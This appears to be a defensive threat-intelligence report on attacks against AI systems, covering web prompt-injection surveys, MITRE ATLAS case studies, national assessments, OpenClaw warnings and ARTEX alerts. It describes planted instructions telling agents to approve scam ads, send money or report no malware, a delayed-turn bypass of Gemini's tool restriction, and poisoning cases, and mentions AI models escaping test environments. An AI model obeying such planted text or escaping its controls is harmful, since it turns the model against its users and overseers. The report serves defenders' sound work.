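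Three research teams searched for injections on real websites and published their findings in 2026. Only Khodayari and colleagues estimated how common injections are. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and confirmed injections on 9,676 of 1.2 billion addresses, or about eight in a million. Adding results from two search engines for internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts.

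The largest group of these injections, 8,894, tried to disrupt AI systems, usually by making them produce nonsense such as random numbers. In 4,093 cases, the injection told AI systems not to reuse personal information or copyrighted text, and in 3,096 it tried to expose automated visitors. Only 13 injections tried to extract secrets or hidden instructions. Some had more than one purpose. Many site owners were using injection as a defence against companies that collect their content, so the presence of an injection does not mean a website is malicious.

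Google also searched Common Crawl for prompt injections and found mostly pranks, attempts to influence AI search results and requests that AI systems stay away. A few tried to steal data or delete files, but none of these used the more advanced methods that researchers had published. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not say how many there were, so the increase could represent a small number of pages.

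Security companies saw more serious attempts. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by a research team at Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam page for "military glasses" aimed at AI systems that review advertisements. The page contained 24 attempts to get the ad approved, hidden in different ways in case some failed. Other pages contained instructions for agents to buy running shoes, make a donation or send $5,000 through PayPal. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling an ad-checking system in use. Unit 42 rates severity by what the attacker wanted, so a crude request to delete a database counts as critical even if no agent would obey it.

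Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint published evidence of real attacks in the same week as Google. In August, Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents. The attempts are real and probably increasing, but there is much less public evidence of successful thefts.

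### Could an agency publish indicators?

Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 known injection phrases, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of the cases they collected. Their search could not find injections that contained none of those phrases, so the collection may understate how much the wording varies. An attacker seeking customer records has good reason to use new wording.

Phrase lists also flag harmless pages. The researchers rejected about half of their 31,206 initial matches, many of which came from tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection. A mail filter that blocked every message with a listed phrase might block an agency's own warning. The phrases are more useful for searching an agent's logs after an incident, when a person can check each match.

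An AI agent that reads a warning containing the text of an attack might follow the quoted instructions, a risk that publishing a file hash does not carry. Unit 42 opened its article with a note telling AI agents to treat the examples as educational and not to obey them. David C's argument implies that such a note cannot guarantee compliance. An agency could instead describe the attack in general terms, or encode the text so that only a matching program decodes it. STIX has no standard object for prompts, so the agency would also need to agree on a format with the recipients.

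Domains are easier to share, and some stay relevant for a long time. Of the affected pages that Khodayari and colleagues could find in an archive from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection. Deciding what to do about a listed site is harder. Unit 42 published 16 websites or page addresses and three payment links. The list includes the scam page and a personal blog with a hidden instruction for models to print the word "cabbage" five million times. Blocking that blog would keep people from a harmless article. On job sites and marketplaces, one advertiser may have placed an injection among thousands of ordinary listings, so blocking the whole site would be even worse.

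An agency could avoid much of this harm by stating each page's apparent purpose and recommending a response. Defenders might block a confirmed scam page but only remove hidden text from a blog. Payment links are more precise than domains, because an organisation can search its agents' activity for attempts to open them. An attacker can replace a link by opening another account, though that takes more effort than rewording a sentence.

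Attackers also reuse methods of hiding text, commonly matching it to the background, covering it with another element or shrinking it until nobody can read it. A defender can compare what a browser displays with what the model receives and remove any text that isn't displayed, whatever its wording. This would miss many attacks, because visible text was the most common delivery method in Unit 42's data, at 37.8%. But only about 5% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found in ordinary page elements were visible. The two teams drew on different data, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for the whole web. Websites also hide legitimate text, such as menus and descriptions for screen readers, and removing all hidden text could deprive an agent of useful information.

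The most promising warning would describe a sequence of tool calls. In the sales example, the agent reads an outside page, looks up a record unrelated to its task and contacts an unfamiliar website. An attacker can change the wording, domain and hiding method but still has to get the data out. David C adds that attackers probably need several attempts, so failed tool calls may reveal an attack before it succeeds. Defenders won't see those failed calls if the attacker practises on a private copy of the same product.

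An agency could publish such a sequence as a technique, but each organisation would have to translate it into the tool names and log format of its own agents. False alarms would be common at first. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that agents may respond differently to identical prompts and that their logs can be long, repetitive and loosely structured. Shared names for weaknesses might help. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) records that Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network asked for an AI vulnerability database similar to CVE. Like CVE, such a database would be better suited to recording flaws in products than hostile web pages.

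No government agency appears to have relayed the web findings in a public alert. The six agencies published their guidance about two months after Unit 42 published its list, but they did not cite it, and their examples of prompt injection are hypothetical. They acknowledge gaps in threat intelligence on agents and ask organisations to work with AI developers and governments to fill them. Palo Alto Networks shared its findings with the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies that use such reports to protect their customers. Other organisations can still copy the 19 addresses from Unit 42's article, but they should check each one before blocking it.

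## MITRE ATLAS and the public databases of attacks on AI

An analyst who wants to publish a technique, such as a telltale sequence of tool calls, needs a catalogue that other defenders use. The main one for AI is MITRE ATLAS. MITRE, the non-profit research organisation that runs the CVE programme, built it with Microsoft and other contributors. ATLAS started in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix and got its present name in 2021, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*.

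MITRE earns most of its income from US government contracts but is not a government agency. Companies have supported much of ATLAS's recent growth through MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which works with private partners and US government organisations, according to Sundar (2026). Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, thank 16 organisations for contributing to the latest phase, including Microsoft, the security company CrowdStrike and several banks.

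### How the catalogue fits together

A tactic is an attacker's aim at one stage of an attack, such as getting into a system or stealing data. A technique is a way of achieving that aim, and a mitigation makes techniques harder to use or less damaging. A case study describes one attack or test as a sequence of techniques, each listed under the tactic it served. One technique can serve several tactics. For example, fooling a model counts as initial access when a fraudster passes a face check, but as defence evasion when malware gets past a detector.

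The July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), version 2026.07, has 16 tactics, 37 mitigations and 68 case studies. The May release had 101 techniques, according to AICSR's archived copy, *MITRE ATLAS* (2026). The catalogue has grown quickly from the 66 techniques and 33 case studies that MITRE's *Updates* (2025) reported in September 2025. MITRE now releases a new version every month, so these counts soon go out of date.

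Fourteen of the sixteen ATLAS tactics come from MITRE ATT&CK, the older catalogue of conventional hacking techniques. The other two are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. AI Model Access covers every way of reaching a model, from sending it queries to obtaining its weights. AI Attack Staging covers preparations such as training a copy of the target to practise on. Attackers can do much of this preparation on their own computers, where the defender cannot see it.

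MITRE also grades the evidence for each technique. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" means it has worked in a realistic test, and "Realized" means attackers have used it. Users can filter the catalogue by these grades, but even the highest grade does not show how often attackers use a technique.

### A poisoning case, technique by technique

In 2020 researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware. Somebody had submitted many variants of the same file to VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for security companies to examine. The variants had 74% to 98% similar code and the same compile time, the recorded time when the source code was turned into a program. The attacker had made them with metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code. Most would not run, but several companies began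 to classify them as the ransomware anyway. MITRE divides the attack into four steps. The clues in the last column come from McAfee's findings.

| Step | Tactic | Technique | What a defender could look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain metame | Resource Development | Adversarial AI Attack Implementations (AML.T0016.000) | Nothing, as this happens out of sight |
| Make variants of a ransomware file | AI Attack Staging | Craft Adversarial Data (AML.T0043) | Identical compile times in supposedly different files |
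| Upload them to VirusTotal | Initial Access | AI Supply Chain Compromise, through data (AML.T0010.002) | A burst of similar files |
| Corrupt the data that detection models learn from | Persistence | Poison Training Data (AML.T0020) | Files labelled as ransomware that do not run |

Poisoning comes under Persistence because its effect lasts until someone removes the data and retrains the model.

A team that finds a similar burst of files can search ATLAS for AML.T0020 to find other attacks of the same type. One is the 2016 attack on Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users coordinated to feed it abusive language, partly through a "repeat after me" function, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours. The Tay and ransomware attacks both used a channel open to anyone, and limiting how much a model learns from unknown contributors would have helped against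 both. NIST's attack identifiers also provide shared names. On 9 November, NIST (2026) published a draft update on attacks against AI agents.

The team can also look up mitigations, such as Maintain AI Dataset Provenance (AML.M0025), which means keeping a history of each dataset's sources and changes. A security company with this history could find all the files from the suspicious batch and retrain without them. It would still have to write its own detection rule, for example one that flags many new files with the same compile time.

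Some case studies show how a mitigation can fail. AML.M0030 recommends restricting an agent's tools once untrusted text has entered its input. Google's Gemini had such a control, which blocked sensitive tools during the conversation turn in which the text arrived. In 2024 the researcher behind the blog Embrace the Red bypassed it by planting instructions that took effect one turn later. A team that builds a similar control can test it against the same technique before relying on it.

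### Real attacks and exercises

MITRE labels 50 of the 68 case studies as exercises and 18, or 26%, as incidents. Three of the 18 incidents are not attacks on AI by real attackers. In one, researchers found that anyone could register for the private code repository of Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, and the entry's later steps describe what an attacker could have done. In the other two, hackers used AI services against other targets. The SesameOp malware received its commands through an OpenAI API, and LAMEHUG, which Ukrainian authorities attributed to the Russian state-backed group APT28, used a language model to write its commands.

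The remaining 15 cases fall into six groups:

| Type of attack | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software, models or tools | 4 | An email tool for AI agents that secretly copied every message to its maker |
| Fooling identity checks | 3 | Two people who passed a Chinese tax office's face checks with animated photos, in a $77 million fraud |
| Taking over computing power or AI accounts | 3 | Criminals who used stolen cloud credentials to offer others access to language models |
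| Poisoning training data | 2 | Tay |
| Evading security software | 2 | Phishing pages with altered logos |
| Copying a model through its answers | 1 | Campaigns against Anthropic's Claude, which Anthropic attributed to three Chinese AI companies |

Several of these attacks achieved little. The altered logos fooled the model that recognised brands, but other parts of the same product still caught the phishing pages. In July 2025 an official release of Amazon's coding assistant included an attacker's instructions to delete users' files, but a syntax error stopped the instructions from running.

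Exercises and incidents also involve different methods. At least 20 of the 50 exercises use prompt injection, but only one incident summary describes it. That incident concerns Skynet, a malware prototype containing a message that instructed AI analysis tools to report no malware. The message failed on every model tested by Check Point, the security company that found it. Researchers have good reason to publish new methods, while criminals prefer methods that make money. ATLAS is therefore strong evidence of what attackers could do, but a team that set its priorities by counting case studies would probably spend too much on prompt injection and too little on stolen credentials.

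Exercises can still reveal a serious danger. In January 2026 the researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published a poisoned add-on for OpenClaw, a personal AI agent, and 16 people downloaded and ran it within eight hours. O'Reilly used the access only to warn them, but an attacker could have taken over their computers.

The mixture of tests and attacks in ATLAS's case studies has misled people who write about it. CyberDefenders' glossary describes the case studies as ["real attacks on real systems"], but in one of them the security company Zenity attacked a customer service agent it had built itself. Krawczyk and colleagues cite an analysis of 500 attacks from a dataset named after ATLAS. That is more than seven times the number of case studies, so the 500 cannot all be attacks that MITRE has documented.

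ATT&CK also has entries for real groups of attackers and their campaigns. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), ATT&CK's October release added AI-related techniques and a campaign in which hackers used AI to breach Mexican government systems. Analysts who study attacks carried out with AI should search ATT&CK as well as ATLAS.

Governments have contributed very little to ATLAS's public record. CERT-UA, Ukraine's incident-response team, is the only government body that MITRE names as the reporter of an incident, and its case, LAMEHUG, was an attack that used AI rather than targeting it. Security companies, researchers and victims reported all 15 attacks on AI.

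The imbalance matters less to teams that test their own systems, because they want to know which attacks would work. Cunningham and Dotter's programme has written scripts for rehearsing prompt injection against an organisation's own chatbot, and the two say MITRE plans to release the code.

### MITRE's incident-sharing scheme

Victims may be more willing to describe an attack if they are not named. In October 2024 MITRE opened a website where anyone can report an incident involving an AI system. The submitter's organisation may then join a trusted group that receives anonymised reports from others. According to IT Brew (2024), organisations get membership in exchange for a report, but according to SecurityWeek, MITRE only considers them for it. The scheme is separate from the US government's reporting channels.

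A report can cover the affected AI components, the system and its users, the attacker, and how the victim detected the incident. MITRE (2024) based the format on STIX 2.1, so members' existing tools should be able to read the conventional parts, but details of a model or prompt would need custom fields. Anonymising a report may take more than deleting the victim's name. If only one hospital uses a certain model to read scans, a description of the model identifies the hospital, but without the description other hospitals learn much less.

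The scheme's results are hard to see from outside. MITRE (2025) planned to speed up incident sharing that year. In May 2026 Cunningham and Dotter listed the programme's achievements, including more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, more than 20 case studies and a first "Rapid Response Report", but did not say how many incidents had been shared. MITRE has added 35 case studies since September 2025. Eight are incidents, and each cites a previously published report. Members may have received other reports in confidence, but there is no sign in the public catalogue that the scheme has revealed a previously unknown attack.

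### The AI Vulnerability Database and the AI Incident Database

Two other public databases record problems with AI, and both cover far more than attacks. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance runs the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), which accepts reports of security flaws, ethical problems such as bias, and poor performance. The Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database (AIID), which collects alleged harms and near-harms involving AI. The figures for both come from Krawczyk and colleagues.

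| | ATLAS | AVID | AIID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 68 case studies | 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports | 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports (March 2026) |
| Activity | Monthly releases | No new vulnerabilities since 2023; two reports in 2025 | Much the largest, with about four reports per incident |
| Attacks on AI | 15 by real attackers | Share unknown | Share unknown |

One of AVID's two reports from 2025 describes a program that classifies text as positive or negative. Its rating of the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" changed with the country. This flaw matters to the program's users, but no attacker was involved. The AIID includes entries on a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian and a wrongful arrest after a mistaken face match.

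The AIID has optional labels for causes and intent, including whether there was an attacker, but most entries lack them, so a count based on the labels would miss many attacks. Krawczyk and colleagues mention a study that found 89 real attack scenarios in ATLAS and the AIID together. Even if all 89 had come from the AIID, they would make up only about 6.5% of its 1,366 incidents. This percentage is a rough guide because the AIID may have been smaller at the time of the study, and the study may not have covered every entry.

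Adding the databases together would count some events more than once. Tay, for example, is in all three. The databases also classify events differently. Language models sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist, and an attacker can publish malware under the invented name. MITRE lists this attack as an exercise, while the AIID has an incident in which developers downloaded such packages, which may have contained malware, thousands of times.

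### Are attacks rare or do they go unreported?

Fifteen documented attacks is a small number for such a widely used technology. Security companies search hard for new kinds of attack, partly because a discovery brings publicity, so they would probably have found more if attacks were common. Criminals have not always used the valuable methods that researchers have described. There is no evidence that anyone exploited the Copilot flaw, and hardly any of the web injections that Khodayari and colleagues found tried to extract secrets.

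Criminals may not need such methods. The man who got past ID.me's identity checks with wigs and forged driving licences filed at least 180 false claims and received at least $3.4 million, according to MITRE. In 2023 a court sentenced him to six years and nine months in prison for this and another fraud.

Other cases suggest that defenders miss attacks. Intruders had been exploiting exposed servers running Ray, a tool for spreading AI jobs over many machines, for at least seven months before researchers at the security company Oligo noticed. The researchers valued the compromised machines at nearly $1 billion. Automated scans did not report the flaw because Ray's maker disputes that it is a vulnerability. The doctored phishing pages were found only because researchers reviewed a detector's uncertain cases. The campaigns to copy Claude used about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries, or roughly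 670 per account on average, which could easily pass for normal use.

Krawczyk and colleagues write that many attacks go unreported or come to light only after a system is in use, but they cite no survey for this. The Australian Signals Directorate cited a survey finding that about a quarter of organisations had been victims of data poisoning, but later dropped it from its guidance. That finding is hard to reconcile with the two poisoning cases in ATLAS. The survey may have overcounted poisoning if respondents included ordinary bad data, or undercounted it if they did not know their models were backdoored.

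The reason so few attacks are recorded probably depends on the type of attack. Fraud and theft of computing power leave missing money or an unexpected bill, so victims usually notice eventually. The public record of these attacks is probably too small mainly because victims don't report them. Backdoors and membership inference may leave no noticeable sign, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that they are rare. The best argument that they are rare is that attackers can usually get what they want by easier methods.

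Searching old records, as the review of the phishing detector did, would provide better evidence than another survey, but it is possible only where operators have kept them. ATLAS's logging mitigation, AML.M0024, recommends storing a model's inputs and outputs and, for agents, each tool call and which agent made it.

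## National threat assessments from Britain, France, the European Union and China

ATLAS records what attackers and researchers have done, but not how likely an attack is. National agencies address likelihood in threat assessments, where analysts use secret and public reports to judge what attackers are doing or will probably do next. Britain, France and the EU have published assessments that cover AI, but these deal mostly with attacks that use AI. In early 2026, Chinese authorities instead issued warnings about a single AI product, the agent OpenClaw.

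### How an assessment is made

The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published on 7 May 2025, draws on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. It builds on an assessment from January 2024 and covers only break-ins to computer systems, not other uses of AI such as influence operations.

British analysts follow common standards from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), which expects them to separate judgements that rest on information from those that rest only on assumptions. They also express likelihood in fixed terms from a scale called the probability yardstick, which PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out. The examples in the last column come from the NCSC assessment.

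| Term | Approximate probability | What NCSC applied it to |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0% to 5% | Everyone having access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% | – |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% | Fully automated advanced attacks by 2027 |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% | Critical systems becoming more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, if defences lag |
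| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% | Technical surprise |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% | More criminal use of AI by 2027 |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% | Attackers exploiting AI systems as a new way in |

Analysts express probabilities in words because few intelligence judgements rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look too precise. "Realistic possibility" sounds weak but means only slightly less than an even chance. If the analysts are well calibrated, about three in ten of the things they call unlikely will happen. NCSC's judgement on automated attacks is therefore consistent with the events of 2026, when AI models escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations, and Britain and Canada issued notices about attacks by AI agents.

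Likelihood is separate from confidence, which PHIA rates as high, moderate or low. Analysts base the confidence rating on the quality of their information, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. Two events can both be "likely" even if one judgement is based on years of good reporting and the other on a few recent articles. NCSC published likelihoods for its AI judgements but no confidence ratings, so readers cannot tell which judgements new evidence might easily overturn.

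ANSSI, the parent agency of CERT-FR, published France's assessment, *L'IA générative face aux attaques informatiques* (2026), on 4 February. It covers only generative AI and lists 36 references alongside the agency's own observations. It has no numerical scale. It often marks other people's unconfirmed claims with the French conditional, so a careless translation could present them as fact. For example, it says that Iranian operators "auraient utilisé" (reportedly used) Google's Gemini.

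ENISA works mainly from open sources, supplemented by anonymised information from EU member states and partner companies. *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025) analyses 4,875 incidents from July 2024 to June 2025 and uses words of estimated probability to distinguish ENISA's own judgements from other people's reports. The next edition (ENISA, 2026), published in September, covers the calendar year 2025. It draws on 8,257 incidents, according to *Europe's technology backbone is becoming a cyber target* (Pogorelec, 2026). The two editions overlap by six months, so adding their totals would count some incidents twice.

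### Observed, reported and expected

The table sorts the statements on attacks against AI by the evidence behind them. The last column is a rough estimate by word count.

| Source | Observed by the agency | Reported by others | Expected or possible | Share on attacks with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC, May 2025 | No case given | No case given | Attackers use AI systems to reach wider networks | About three-quarters |
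| ANSSI, February 2026 | No case; it knew of no poisoned training data | Malicious models, malware under package names invented by AI, more than 100,000 stolen ChatGPT accounts | Sabotage through poisoned data, attacks through connected tools | About three-fifths |
| Boutemeur and colleagues, October 2025 | No case shown to be ENISA's own | Malicious models, hidden instructions for coding assistants, flaws in Langflow and Copilot | Greater exposure as companies adopt AI | About half of a two-page section |
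| Chinese warnings, February and March 2026 | OpenClaw installations with risky settings | Published flaws in OpenClaw | Hidden instructions that leak keys, malicious add-ons | None |

None of the three European assessments describes an attack on an AI system that the issuing agency investigated. They contain more first-hand evidence about attackers' use of AI. During its investigations, for example, ANSSI several times found websites, apparently generated by AI, that hosted malware or collected technical details about visitors.

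The September 2026 ENISA edition has no chapter on AI. Its summary describes criminals, state-linked groups and propagandists making more use of AI during 2025, and ENISA's *Exploring the evolution of the cyber threat landscape* predicts that this use will increase. The headline statistics divide incidents into types such as DDoS attacks, which flood a website with traffic (51.3%), and unauthorised access (39.5%). A stolen model or a hijacked AI server could be counted as unauthorised access, but it would not be identifiable in the figures. ANSSI's general yearly report, *Cyber Threat Overview 2025* (2026), likewise places AI under the evolution of attackers' tools.

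Boutemeur and colleagues write that public evidence suggests people misuse AI tools more often than they try to compromise AI systems. This is plausible, but their method would give a similar result even if attacks on AI were fairly common. Ransomware gangs and DDoS groups often announce their own attacks, but spying campaigns come to light six months to more than four years later, and a backdoor in a model could stay hidden just as long. Boutemeur and colleagues also warn that more reports about a threat may reflect readers' interest rather than more attacks.

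ANSSI writes that it had received no reports of attackers tampering with a generative model's training data. The Australian Signals Directorate, by contrast, claims that attackers were already poisoning such data. ANSSI's statement is a good reason to doubt that known poisoning incidents are common in France, but the agency does not say whether it looked for undiscovered ones.

### Checking the sources

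The assessments share sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. ANSSI cites the NCSC's 2025 assessment when it predicts that AI will improve attacks, so the French judgement partly repeats the British one.

The French and EU agencies also both mention slopsquatting, which means publishing malware under package names that language models invent. Both cite the same blog post by the security company Socket, so they are not independent confirmations. Boutemeur and colleagues, writing for the EU agency, say only that someone had introduced the term, whereas ANSSI writes that attackers use the method.

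Boutemeur and colleagues make a much broader claim in the executive summary of their assessment than their evidence supports. In the main text, they write that more than 80% of phishing emails identified over six months reportedly involved some use of AI, a figure from KnowBe4, which sells security training. In the summary, they give the same figure for observed "social engineering activity worldwide", which also includes fraudulent phone calls and text messages.

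The summary also lists "model poisoning techniques" among attackers' methods. The main text's example is a ReversingLabs report on attackers who distributed malicious software through hosted models and Python packages. That kind of attack is different from poisoning training data. A file scanner may detect it but is little help against poisoned data.

The vulnerabilities in the same section need checking too:

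- **Langflow.** Boutemeur and colleagues mention the discovery of a critical flaw but do not say there that attackers were using it, although CISA had listed it as exploited five months before ENISA published.
- **Microsoft 365 Copilot.** Their sentence appears to describe the Copilot flaw as remote code execution, like Langflow's, but it was a prompt-injection flaw.
- **CVE-2024-27564.** They place this flaw in OpenAI's ChatGPT. It is in an unrelated developer's open-source web interface that is also called ChatGPT. OpenAI's customers have nothing to patch, but anyone who installed that interface does.

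A security team should therefore look up each CVE identifier before acting on an assessment. ANSSI's text is misleading in a similar but less serious way when it says that some malicious models can install a backdoor as soon as someone downloads them. A pickle file is dangerous only when loaded, so a copy saved to a quarantined disk is safe as long as no tool opens it automatically.

Assessments also go out of date. In February 2026, ANSSI knew of no confirmed attack that used a previously unknown flaw found by generative AI. Seven months later, AI agents exploited the undisclosed flaw in MONAI Label.

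### One NCSC judgement in detail

The NCSC observes that companies increasingly connect AI to their internal systems, their data and the equipment that runs industrial processes. It writes that threat actors "will almost certainly exploit this additional threat vector." On the probability yardstick, "almost certainly" means a probability of at least 95%.

The judgement is about attackers in general, not about any particular organisation. Suppose 100,000 organisations run connected AI systems, and each has the same independent chance p of an attack. The chance that attackers exploit at least one is

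1 − (1 − p)^100,000.

If p is only 0.003%, the result is about 95%. "Almost certain" is therefore compatible with either a very small or a large risk to each organisation. A manager who entered 95% in the company's own risk register would be misreading the sentence.

The judgement was also a safe forecast, because CISA had confirmed attacks on Langflow servers two days before NCSC published it, and criminals had been taking over exposed Ray clusters since at least 2023.

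The NCSC gives some support for its judgement by listing four methods that attackers can already use to reach other systems through an AI system: direct prompt injection, indirect prompt injection, software vulnerabilities and supply-chain attacks. It names no incident, product or attacker for any of them. It also gives no confidence rating or references, so readers cannot tell whether the analysts had classified cases or relied on published research.

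The list is still useful because all four methods lead to the same danger, that an attacker who controls the AI system can use its connections. Someone who runs a model should therefore start by writing down everything its server can reach. For example, a hospital chatbot that answers questions about visiting hours might run on the same internal network as the patient database. An attacker who broke into the chatbot's server through an unpatched flaw could try to reach the database from there, even though the chatbot never needed access to it.

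The hospital should put the chatbot on a separate network and block all connections except those it needs. If a later version needs to look up appointments, it should get an account that can only read appointments. The hospital should also keep the chatbot's software and libraries up to date, as NCSC advises, and avoid reusing passwords or access keys across systems. Updates will not remove prompt injection, which NCSC's David C thinks developers may never fully fix, so the limits on access matter even on a fully patched server. ANSSI makes a similar recommendation, warning that without strict separation, an attack on an AI system could expose the data it handles and compromise connected systems.

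The NCSC's judgement supports only some kinds of AI security spending. It concerns attacks that use the model as a way into something else, and the four methods it lists do not explicitly include data poisoning, evasion or copying a model through its answers. A bank worried about criminals fooling its fraud detector would need other evidence to justify spending on defences.

The NCSC warns that competition may lead companies that build AI products to put early release ahead of security. It also lists practices that would help an attacker, including weak encryption, poor management of login credentials and the collection of large amounts of user data. Collecting less data is a simple precaution that limits what an intruder can steal.

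In November 2026 ENISA made a much broader judgement, rating the threat level across the EU as "substantial" and pointing to geopolitical instability and breakthroughs in AI, according to *European cyber security watchdog* (Kitson, 2026). A rating this broad may help a government argue for a larger security budget, but it doesn't identify anything a model's operator could change.

### China's warnings about OpenClaw

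OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people install on their own computers and connect to their files, email and messaging accounts. It became popular in January 2026, too late for ENISA's 2025 data. On 5 February, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology warned through its platform for sharing information on threats and vulnerabilities that it had found some OpenClaw installations at high risk because of default or careless settings. It told organisations to check whether outsiders could reach their installations over the internet and to tighten logins and access controls.

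CNCERT followed on 10 March with a notice on WeChat, China's most popular messaging app. That was a sensible way to reach people who had installed OpenClaw themselves and had no security team. CNCERT named four risks:

- A web page with hidden instructions could trick the agent into revealing the keys that give access to a user's systems.
- The agent could misunderstand a request and delete emails or other important data.
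- Malicious add-ons could steal keys or install further malware.
- Attackers could use flaws in OpenClaw that researchers had already made public.

The second risk is an accident rather than an attack. Jamieson O'Reilly's test with a poisoned add-on in January had already provided good evidence for the third risk.

CNCERT advised users to keep OpenClaw's management port (the network entrance its owner uses to control it) off the public internet and to isolate the agent from the rest of the computer. It also told them not to store keys as plain text, to install only signed add-ons from trusted sources, and to turn off automatic updates for add-ons. Turning off updates protects users if an add-on's author adds malicious code to a later version, but users then have to install security fixes by hand.

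A network administrator could act on the Chinese warnings the same day by searching the company's computers for OpenClaw, checking the port and listing the add-ons. The NCSC assessment gives administrators nothing similar to check. But the Chinese warnings did not identify an attacker or provide file hashes, so they were of limited help in determining whether someone had already broken in.

The ministry's platform soon published another list of things OpenClaw users should and should not do. Bloomberg reported in March that Chinese authorities had also told state-run companies and government agencies not to install OpenClaw on office computers. A ban on one product is easy to enforce but narrow, because hidden instructions, malicious add-ons and mistaken deletions can affect any agent with similar access. An office that replaced OpenClaw with a rival would still need most of CNCERT's precautions.

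## The ARTEX alerts of November 2026

China's warnings about OpenClaw dealt with an agent that outsiders might turn against its owner. In October and November 2026, US, Canadian and British agencies warned about agents that attackers run themselves, often with a tool called ARTEX. These attacks use AI but target ordinary websites, cloud accounts and office networks, so the warnings offer little to someone protecting a model's data or weights. The warnings do show how agencies and companies can share what they know when many of them see the same threat at once.

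### Agentic offensive frameworks

Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses they find. An agentic offensive framework automates much of that work by connecting a language model to security-testing tools. The operator sets a goal in plain language, and AI agents carry out the work, choosing each step based on the results of the previous one. Researchers build such systems openly. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested their own system alongside six existing agents and ten human professionals on a large university's live network.

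ARTEX has no model of its own, so users connect it to one from an outside provider. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), attackers have mostly chosen Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's. A developer called Autumn-27 released ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2026. The FBI dates the release to July, while *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) dates it to August. The developer intended it for authorised testing and withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse. By then people had copied the project more than 12,000 times, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026), and copies are still in circulation.

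### Five weeks of warnings

- 25 October: the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat bulletin* (2026) warned that AI agents were accelerating attacks.
- 30 October: Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), written with its incident responders at Mandiant, gave advice on countering ARTEX and similar tools.
- 5 November: Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) described attackers using ARTEX to look for access credentials that developers had left in public code.
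- 6 November: Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) reported that a criminal group it calls Storm-3358 had begun attacking financial organisations in October.
- 13 November: the FBI published its overview as a Flash, its format for warning security teams about a current threat.
- 16 November: Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported on wider criminal and state use of AI agents.
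- 21 November: Canada issued its advisory on ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI and PentAGI.
- By 25 November: Britain's agency published NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*.
- 25 November: Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) named six groups that had used the tool.
- 30 November: CISA issued its alert, CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), and emailed it to subscribers the next morning.

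On 30 November, the FBI also launched a defence campaign called Countershift, which Caputo (2026) reported the same day in *New FBI program targets AI cyberattacks*. The FBI's director publicised it on 1 December.

The FBI says malicious use of ARTEX had begun by August at the latest, but it published two weeks after Google, and CISA published a month after Google. Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos called the US response late (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*). Canada's agency had already warned in September that attackers were using AI to find and attack industrial control systems exposed to the internet.

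### Comparing the notices

| Notice | Indicators, where known | Techniques | Victims | Recommended actions, where known | Source of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 30 October | – | Highly automated intrusions | – | Advice on countering the frameworks | Recent intrusions |
| Microsoft, 6 November | – | Credential theft | Financial organisations | – | Its own threat researchers |
| FBI, 13 November | Promised in the summary | Detailed list with ATT&CK numbers | Ten sectors, two campaigns described | Aimed at internet-facing, cloud and supplier systems | Largely outside research, with references |
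| Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 21 November | – | How the tools speed up each stage | Canadian organisations targeted, not necessarily breached | Refers readers to its October bulletin | Its own analysis, plus public reports |
| NCSC, by 25 November | – | Rapid attempts on internet-facing services | Unnamed; some had downtime, others intruders | – | Incidents since September |
| CISA, 30 November | None | Signs of automated activity | Federal, state and local bodies, critical infrastructure | Full list | Incidents it responded to, plus links |
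| FBI Countershift, 30 November | – | Six changes in the threat | – | One action for each change | The FBI's experience |

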